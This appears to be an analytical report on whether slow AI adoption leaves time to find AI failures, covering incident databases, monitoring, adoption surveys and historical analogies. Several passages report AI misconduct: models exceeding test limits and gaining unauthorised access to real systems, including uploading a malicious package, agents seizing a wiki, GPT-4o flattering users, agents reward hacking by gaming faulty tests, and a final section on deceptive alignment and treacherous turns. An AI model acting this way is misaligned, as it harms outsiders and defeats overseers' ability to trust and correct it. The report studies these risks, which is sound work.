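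Missing incidents are a bigger problem than late ones. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, and Abraham and colleagues compared the news-based database with these reports. From 2019 to early 2025, the database gained at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.123). Shifting them by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation to no more than 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

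The official record and the news-based database sometimes moved in opposite directions. After the self-driving car company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the official record fell to almost zero, but measured risk in the news-based database rose over the following months because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a general bias behind such results, in which news reports favour sudden, dramatic events, especially those covered in English, over harms that build up slowly or affect many people slightly. The number of entries can also rise because journalists pay more attention, more people use AI, or each use becomes more dangerous.

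One example concerns chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries described individual people and three described safety tests. The other three, which probably account for most of the apparent increase, combined many cases, and one of them drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single disclosure by a company with access to usage data can therefore change the public record far more than years of news stories about individual victims.

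Even a complete list of incidents would often leave their causes unclear. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack the evidence an investigator would need, such as an agent's activity logs and its written reasoning. Developers have that evidence, but they still may not find the cause quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial and may have caused the problem only in combination.

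### Failures that people notice before monitors do

Developers and cloud companies can detect failures without waiting for news reports, because they run automatic monitors on their own systems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this monitoring worked at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. The study compared hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

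People, such as engineers and customers, were the first to report 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other services. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. This was partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and partly because Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of software. The AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors caught, compared with about 74 in the other services.

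Ordinary monitors are good at detecting a server that stops responding or a sudden rise in failed requests, but much worse at recognising a bad answer, because the request still completes without an error. Among the serious incidents that the researchers studied in detail, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as nonsense or harmful text that a filter should have blocked, and users often had to report these. Incidents that people reported also took longer to deal with, partly because they more often went to the wrong team first.

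Most of the incidents in the study were slow or failed services, so the 38.3% is not an estimate of how often people are first to notice harmful AI behaviour. Microsoft also withheld actual times, so the study doesn't include how many hours or days passed before somebody noticed. The data end in early 2024, and Sidhu and colleagues describe newer systems in which AI classifiers screen conversations as they happen and slower monitors review the logs afterwards. These should catch more bad output, but people still have to check the alerts, and a developer's monitors may miss harm that appears only in a user's life offline.

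### Evidence that nobody had read

Several incidents that came to light in 2026 had been in developers' logs for months. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, the AI developer Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

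The search itself was quick. Anthropic began it on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day, began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 computers ran it. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic did not know that its model was responsible until the July review.

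The discovery lag for these failures depended mainly on whether anyone was looking. Asbestos researchers had to wait decades for the disease to develop, but the evidence against Claude was complete as soon as each test ended. More users would not have revealed it sooner, nor would more time without a search. Anthropic looked after another company's disclosure gave it a reason to. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar way, during a retrospective search of billions of agent runs.

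Such searches can miss incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had overlooked. They contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Anthropic disclosed it in September and then scanned roughly 481 million records. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

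Outside testers were faster in one case where they were already examining the models. The UK government's AI Security Institute began a routine cybersecurity test on 25 July and told OpenAI on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the test's limits, so someone noticed within nine days. On 4 August the institute reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

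Companies do not always disclose the failures they notice. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence about products in general use. The agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, and Anthropic's models were being tested with some safeguards switched off. Both companies' systems harmed or endangered outsiders before any ordinary customer was involved, so a long release lag alone would not have protected those outsiders.

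The known delays range from a few days to about seven months. They are also biased towards the short end, for the same reason as the early device recalls. If an agent failure from March 2026 takes two years to find, nobody will know about it until 2028.

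## How fast is society coming to depend on AI?

A discovery lag of several months is dangerous only if society comes to depend on AI quickly. No statistical agency directly measures when dependence begins. Agencies and economists measure adoption, but their figures for the United States since late 2025 range from about 5% to 78%, depending on what they count.

### Trying AI and relying on it

By the broadest measure, about 55% of American workers in March 2026 said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, such as writing or looking up information, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). In the previous week, 24% of these users had used AI every day and 30% had not used it at all. Daily users therefore made up about 13% of all workers. A February Gallup poll of 23,717 employees found the same share of daily users,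 according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

| Measure (United States, 2026) | Result | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI for at least one work task | 55% of workers | March |
| Use generative AI for work | 40.5% of workers | August |
| Use AI for work at least a few times a week | 28% of workers | February |
| Have AI doing a task that once went to a colleague or contractor | 20% of workers | July |
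| Use AI for work every day | 13% of workers | February |
| Working time spent using generative AI | 5.3% of hours | August |

The most detailed series comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that the share who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that use for work rose from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period.

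Both figures then fell, to 60.8% and 40.5% in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey and gives no reason for the drop. Earlier waves included about 3,500 workers each, so chance alone would rarely move the work figure by more than two or three points. Summer holidays are an unlikely cause, because use for work rose in the same quarter of 2025. A change in who answered the survey might explain the fall, and one wave is not enough evidence to conclude that workers are giving up AI.

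Survey estimates of regular use also differ. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, while *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported a figure of 28% from a study involving Gallup. The higher figure could be inflated if people who answer online surveys for money are keener on AI than average. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Real-Time Population Survey's estimates for ChatGPT closely match those from a survey that selected people by address and included some without internet access.

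Working hours are a better guide to dependence than the number of users. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Much of the difference between that range and the latest figure of 5.3% comes from measurement. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 4.1% for roughly the same period in 2024, which is already above the top of the earlier range, and 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026. On a consistent measure, the share grew by about half in under two years, then fell in August.

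These percentages are approximate because workers choose from a few broad answers about how many days they used AI and for how long. Someone who used it on five days, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day, could have spent anywhere from 1.25 to 5 hours on it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming take the midpoint, about 3.1 hours.

People also use AI very unevenly, which the average doesn't show. If the 39.2% of workers who use AI spend 6.3% of all working hours on it, the average user spends about 16% of the week with it, or more than six hours out of 40. Senior managers use it much less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that they averaged 1.5 hours a week. The people who decide whether a firm could do without AI may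 therefore have little experience of how their staff use it.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates for firms vary even more. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) discusses a Federal Reserve comparison of three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, a survey of workers found that 41% used generative AI for their jobs, and the Atlanta Fed's business survey gave 78%.

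The Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 staff. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by headcount, so if the bank's executive reports any use of AI, all 40,000 employees count toward its estimate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that weighting the Census Bureau's data by employment raises its estimate of AI use from 18% to 32%. More than half of the businesses tracked by Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

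The Census Bureau's survey has the longest record, though two changes of wording interrupt it. The Bureau first asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about "any business function", which includes simple tasks like drafting emails. With that wording, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to a table from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

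Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the second change followed an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many businesses. Use is rising fastest among large firms, from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October for those with at least 250 employees.

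Between November 2025 and October 2026, the number of firms using AI for every 100 that did not rose from 21 to 33. If adoption followed a logistic curve at that pace, it would take about nine years to go from 1% to 50% of firms, close to the slow case in the earlier worked example. Answers to the older question imply nearly the same pace. By contrast, a third of workers were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, and growth has been more gradual since.

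Firms have also predicted their own adoption well. In surveys from the winter of 2025–26, they expected the national adoption rate to reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.8% in late July. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that their plans for the first half of 2025 were also accurate. For ordinary business uses, such surveys could give regulators about six months' notice of changes in adoption.

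### Faster than the personal computer?

According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers (PCs) took. In the original 2024 study, which covered all adults, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40% used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for PCs after three. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI had spread faster than the PC. They estimated that leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users, but that adoption was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

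Narayanan and Kapoor object that these comparisons ignore price and intensity of use. A PC was a major purchase, while anyone with a phone or computer can try a chatbot for free. If 20% of workers spend 25% of their working time on a PC, and 40% spend 5% of theirs on a chatbot, the chatbot has twice as many users. But the PC accounts for 5% of all working hours and the chatbot for only 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it quite possible that generative AI has spread much more slowly than the PC did.

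The ranking also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 leaves out the earlier language models that OpenAI sold to developers, just as counting from the first mass-market PC leaves out the hobbyist kits of the 1970s. The ranking also depends on whose adoption is counted, since only a quarter of firms in the Census Bureau's survey use AI nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch.

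AI is cheap, so it is easy to adopt and, at first, easy to abandon. Fast adoption is therefore poor evidence of dependence. Slow growth in average hours is only moderately good evidence against dependence, because AI needs no new wiring or machines, and a firm can reorganise work around it much sooner than factory owners could around electric motors.

### What happens when the tool is taken away

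Dependence on a technology is easiest to see when people lose access to it, as they do briefly during an outage. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked it there after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Many Italians also looked for ways to get around the block.

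A larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), had more mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither paper suggests deep dependence, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Most outages last hours, so they can show whether people can wait for a tool to return but not whether they can work without it.

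A second sign is loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after.

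Before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. All the doctors were experienced, so the result does not come from trainees who had never learned to work unaided.

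The study was observational and covered only 19 doctors, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. If the effect is real, though, adoption became partly irreversible within three months, even though the centres still had their staff and equipment and could switch the AI off at any time. If a centre had switched it off, its patients would have been worse off than if the AI had never come, at least until the doctors regained their skills. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to show how long that might take.

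Withdrawal is harder still if the people who once did the work have left. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults. Of these, 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Workers kept 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. This could mean that the outputs were good or that people checked them lightly. Epoch AI notes that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality.

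Most of these colleagues probably still have jobs. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's supplement for winter 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years.

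Call centres are further along. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. But in the Philippines, call centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, 2026).

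Nearly 95% of the peak workforce remains, so the industry as a whole could take work back from AI. This would be harder for a company that has closed its own call centre, although it may find experienced people in related jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. They would keep many of the right skills for a few years, but they would have to be willing to return.

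Replacing a supplier also takes time. In late February 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days, but the Defense Department got six months to phase Claude out. According to The Next Web (June 2026), Claude was reportedly running in Maven, a military targeting system, when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

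Officials allowed six months for the work, but it may have taken more or less time. Anthropic also challenged the designation in court. Still, a chatbot that answers staff questions can switch to another company's model with little trouble, while a model inside classified systems takes much longer to remove, even for a government that wants it gone at once.

An agency that replaces Claude with another model is still just as dependent on AI. Switching is enough if the failure is limited to one supplier, but if all the leading models share the fault, the agency has to be able to work without any of them, which nobody tested in 2026.

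### Will high-stakes work stay slow?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would spread slowly in high-stakes work, partly because they expected governments to regulate new uses as they arose. Their example was the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the crash, which led to new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading. The example also supports their critics, because high-frequency trading was already in wide use when the crash exposed the danger. The new rules limited the damage it could do but did not end the market's dependence on it.

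Data from individual jobs mostly fit the slow view. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether they used generative AI for the ten most important tasks in their occupation. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but no task had a usage rate above 70%. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) adds that at least half of workers use AI for less than 3% of tasks. Use was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of these tasks involve care or safety, and the researchers suggest that liability may limit AI use there.

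The same study gives a reason to expect faster growth. People who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, and those whose jobs included tasks well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers learn the tool where the benefit is clear and then apply it elsewhere with little extra effort. If so, use could spread from routine work into more serious work without any manager deciding that AI's track record justified it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on that decision being made.

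Many AI researchers have expected a long delay between capability and full deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap was about a third shorter than in a survey a year earlier. The forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI, and slightly rewording a question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years.

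In the Census Bureau's survey, 25.3% of health care firms used AI in late October 2026, compared with 25.0% of all firms. Mistakes in health care can kill, so if high stakes slowed adoption across whole industries, these firms should be well behind the rest. Within the sector, nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. However, FRED Blog's ranking, based on payment data, places health care behind information, finance, manufacturing and retail.

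Neither source shows what health care firms use AI for. A clinic that drafts appointment letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets AI read scans, though only the second is good evidence of high-stakes adoption. The large surveys of workers are limited in a similar way. They ask which tasks people use AI for and how often, but rarely what would happen if the AI's answer were wrong.

The 2026 evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how deeply AI has entered most work, but only partly supports their claim that the stakes determine the speed of adoption. Those who expect rapid adoption were right about individual users and, increasingly, about large firms. They can also cite Maven as an example of AI in highly consequential work, although Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military uses from their analysis. In most civilian workplaces, there still appears to be time to discover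 AI failures before people come to depend on the technology. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that a single hospital department can begin to depend on AI within months, while national figures for working hours barely change.

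## Which failures can early users not reveal?

Having time to find failures before people depend on AI helps only if early use can reveal those failures. Early use may miss rare failures, which by the 3/*p* rule may take millions of uses to appear. No amount of early use would reveal others, because they never happen to early users or happen in a form that nobody can recognise.

### Failures that need scale

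Some products are harmless until many copies of them act together. CFCs were one example, and German solar power is another. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small generators, including rooftop solar systems, to switch off immediately if the grid frequency rose to 50.2 hertz (Hz), slightly above the normal 50. A rising frequency means that the grid has too much power, so it helps if a few generators switch off. Solar power's contribution was negligible when the rules were introduced, but by mid-2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, and Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys wrote that up to 14 GW could disconnect at once. The European grid could cope with a sudden loss of only 3 GW.

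If *N* systems with an average capacity of *c* share the same cut-off, the sudden loss is *Nc*. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the German grid technology forum FNN, counted about 315,000 systems that needed changing, with a combined capacity of about 9 GW. That is an average of 29 kW each, so about 105,000 of them could exceed the limit. An early owner could have tested one system for years and found that it did what the rules required. The frequency in Germany reached 50.2 Hz during a European grid failure in 2006, but the country still had too little solar power for this to matter.

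Engineers identified the danger before a grid fault occurred on a sunny day. New systems could use safer settings from April 2011 and had to use them from January 2012. Correcting the systems already on roofs took much longer. Most needed only new software or settings, but technicians usually had to visit the smaller ones, and FNN expected the technicians to handle 8,500 to 11,000 a month. It estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, excluding administration.

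In July 2012 the government ordered the work finished by the end of 2014. By then the estimate had risen to about 400,000 systems, which would take three years to change even at the fastest expected rate. Technicians had changed about 200,000 by August 2014, according to pv magazine (2014), which attributed delays to the number of network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers involved. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), grid operators also had to deal with a similar fault at 49.5 Hz in about 21,000 other plants.

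The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 had more to do with how traders interacted than with how many there were. A mutual fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It would therefore sell faster whenever other traders traded more with each other, even if nobody new wanted to buy.

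Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and other middlemen never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, and standing offers to buy fell below 1% of their morning level. A five-second trading halt stopped the fall in futures, but investors made more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

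The high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash of 6 May 2010 as on the three days before it, so watching them on an ordinary day would not have revealed the danger. People noticed the crash within minutes, but understanding it took longer. Regulators released their findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

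AI agents can also behave differently around other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

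| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| Work by six neighbours in a network of 256, at least one of whom had cheated | 44% |
| Work by six neighbours in a network of 256, none of whom had cheated | 2% |

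In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, that share reached only 12%. All 3,055 agents in the networks that went on to a second problem obeyed the rule, so the habit did not persist there.

Contact between agents mattered more than team size. In teams of 256 with no earlier work to look at, only two of 159 agents cheated. A trial with two agents could therefore have revealed this weakness, while any number of single-agent trials would have missed it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results do not establish how often such cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.

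Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the behavior of a group of agents can depend on its size. They simulated agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word from two options. With one pair of words, a single agent based on Meta's Llama model preferred the first word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. Above a certain size, a group settled on the same word every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

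A trial with 20 agents could therefore be conclusive for one model and misleading for another. But Flint and colleagues also derived equations that predict the behavior of very large groups from the choices of individual agents. As with the solar systems, calculation may reveal what a small trial would miss, at least in a game this simple.

### Slow harms with many possible causes

Social media had 4.3 billion users by 2021, and researchers still disagree about whether it harms young people's mental health. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that it does. He blamed the move from play-based to phone-based childhood, between about 2010 and 2015, for a rise in adolescent anxiety, depression and self-harm. Grimes and Ohakpougwu (2026), who are open critics of his book, set out six researchers' objections in *Panic First, Evidence Later*, including that Haidt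 relies on correlations, that the effects are very small and that data from other countries do not fit.

Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook's gradual launch. The site started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with national surveys of student health. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges where access had stayed the same. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise in depression from 25% of students to 27%.

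Nobody could have noticed such a change by watching individual students. At a college of 1,000, about 250 would have been depressed anyway and 20 more because of Facebook, and nothing would have distinguished the two groups. A simple trial would need roughly 7,500 students with Facebook and 7,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If Facebook had given 2% of its users a distinctive rash, 150 users would probably have been enough to reveal it.

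The staggered launch created the comparison groups that such a trial needs, and the surveys dated from the same years. Still, the study appeared 16 years after Facebook opened to the public, partly because of the nature of the harm and partly because nobody had combined the launch and survey records in this way.

Later studies have not settled the matter. In *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, Cotton and Gleeson (2026) reviewed 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and found only a very weak link between time on social media and symptoms of anxiety or depression. In *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, Dolan (2026) reports a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents that measured compulsive use instead of time spent. The results suggest that compulsive use and depression can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence,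 especially among girls, but the study found no such cycle for anxiety.

These results could all be correct. Hours of use may be a poor measure of compulsion, and a weak average link could hide a strong one in a minority. Comparing heavy users with light users can also miss harm that affects both. A student who rarely opens Facebook may still suffer if friends now arrange their social lives there. Braghieri and colleagues' estimate includes such effects because they studied whole colleges, but they warn that it cannot cover features Facebook added later.

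Tracing the harm to a particular product is harder still. Cotton and Gleeson note that mental disorders among Australians aged 16 to 24 rose from 26% in 2007 to 39% in 2022, while smartphones gave young people constant access to social media. Even if phones were to blame, no one could tell from the trend which app did the damage, or whether the real problem was lost sleep. Australia has restricted access for under-16s anyway, and Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026), another critical response to Haidt, mentions court verdicts against Meta over social media addiction. An AI tool that made pupils slightly worse at writing would be similarly hard to identify as the cause, particularly if they used several tools at once.

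### People unlike the first users

Early adopters are seldom representative of later users. Suppose a product harms 5% of vulnerable users and 0.1% of everyone else. If 2% of early adopters are vulnerable, the product harms about 0.2% of early adopters. If vulnerable people later make up 30% of all users, the overall rate rises to about 1.6%, eight times as high, even though the product hasn't changed.

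Facebook's effects varied in this way. Braghieri and colleagues found the greatest harm among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics made them most susceptible to mental illness. The harm was also especially large among poorer students, those living off campus and those outside fraternities and sororities. The researchers suspect that Facebook led students to compare their social lives unfavourably with those of others, which would most hurt those who already felt left out.

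A trial among well-connected students at Harvard would therefore probably have understated the harm elsewhere. This is an inference from differences among students, since the study covered only people in college. When Facebook opened to the public, its new users included younger and older people, and the college results may not apply well to them.

People can also change what they use a product for. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, acknowledges that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. Flattery does little damage to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it can feed a distressed person's anger or encourage an impulsive decision. Developers can recruit vulnerable people for trials, with suitable safeguards, but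 they first have to guess who those people are and what they will use the product for.

### Updates that reach everyone at once

When a product updates itself automatically, there may be no early adopters to discover a new fault before it reaches everyone else. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers an update that made them crash. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled more than 8.5 million computers, according to The Stack.

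CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software first to its own staff, then to volunteer early adopters, and only later to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that frequent updates to its threat-detection data skipped these stages because they had to keep pace with new attacks. These updates went straight to customers, including those who had chosen to stay on an older version of the main software.

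CrowdStrike had tested this type of update in March and then released four updates of this type without trouble. In July it released two more, one of which contained faulty data that an automatic checker missed because of a bug. CrowdStrike had trusted the update partly because of the March test and the earlier successes. Even if all the updates were alike, four successes would be weak evidence, since a type of update that failed 53% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing them. CrowdStrike has since promised to release these updates in stages.

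OpenAI first released GPT-4o's flattering update to a small group of users, and they liked it. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' approval when it decided to release the update widely. A larger trial of the same kind would not have revealed the fault either, and would only have made OpenAI more confident.

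| | CrowdStrike update | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 19 July 2024 | 24–25 April 2025 |
| Time until the company recognised the fault | 78 minutes at most | About three days |
| Time until it had withdrawn the update | 78 minutes | About five days |
| Reach | Over 8.5 million computers | A service with 500 million weekly users |
| Favourable evidence before release | Four earlier updates had worked | Test users liked the model |

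The times run from the start of each release. The user figure comes from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem, and includes people who did not use the faulty model.

Both companies acted quickly because the faults were easy to notice and they could withdraw the updates centrally. But withdrawing CrowdStrike's update only protected computers that had not yet received it. Customers and engineers had to restore the others, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day, but it could not take back advice that people had already acted on. A subtler fault could have reached just as many people and stayed in place for months.

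### Good behaviour in minor roles

Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary robot loses its owners' trust because it steals paperclips. A more capable robot might pay for the paperclips and misbehave only once it controlled something important. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes such a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share its developers' aims during training but reveals different priorities after deployment, once it is capable enough to act on them. Researchers call the underlying condition deceptive alignment.

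Developers train an AI system by rewarding its behavior because they cannot directly reward its goals. Training could therefore produce a system with a goal they would reject. If that system can tell when people are watching it, and can predict that they will retrain it or shut it down for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well. It would pass the same tests as a trustworthy system until it had enough power or freedom to pursue its goal.

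On this view, a good record in minor roles is very weak evidence that an AI system is not deceptive. Suppose a hospital initially thinks there is a 1% chance that its new AI system is deceptive. If a deceptive system would never slip up in a minor task, the probability is still 1% after 3,000 tasks without a problem. If it would slip up once in every 1,000 tasks, and staff would always notice, the probability falls to about 0.05% after the same record. Much therefore depends on how well a deceptive system could control itself, and on whether people have other ways to catch it.

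Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their original essay that deception is an engineering problem, though an important one. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception. But they argue that developers routinely test for it, that better AI also makes it easier to detect, and that developers can examine a model's internal workings. Safeguards outside the model can limit the damage if these methods fail. In their view, the problem looks hopeless only if one assumes a superintelligence that can defeat every attempt to expose its deception.

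Inspecting models for deception is a reasonable answer to the claim that deception is undetectable, but relying on it means giving up part of the argument from slow diffusion. Developers would still learn over time, but through research. Thousands of satisfied customers in less critical settings would add little, because a deceptive system would satisfy them too.

Vaid's experiments suggest that a model's record can mislead even without deception. A model that rarely cheated when working alone almost always cheated under the same rule after seeing another cheat accepted. The agents often gave that acceptance as their reason, which fits Vaid's explanation that they took it as permission. A company that moved such a model into a team because of its clean solo record would have been relying on the wrong evidence.

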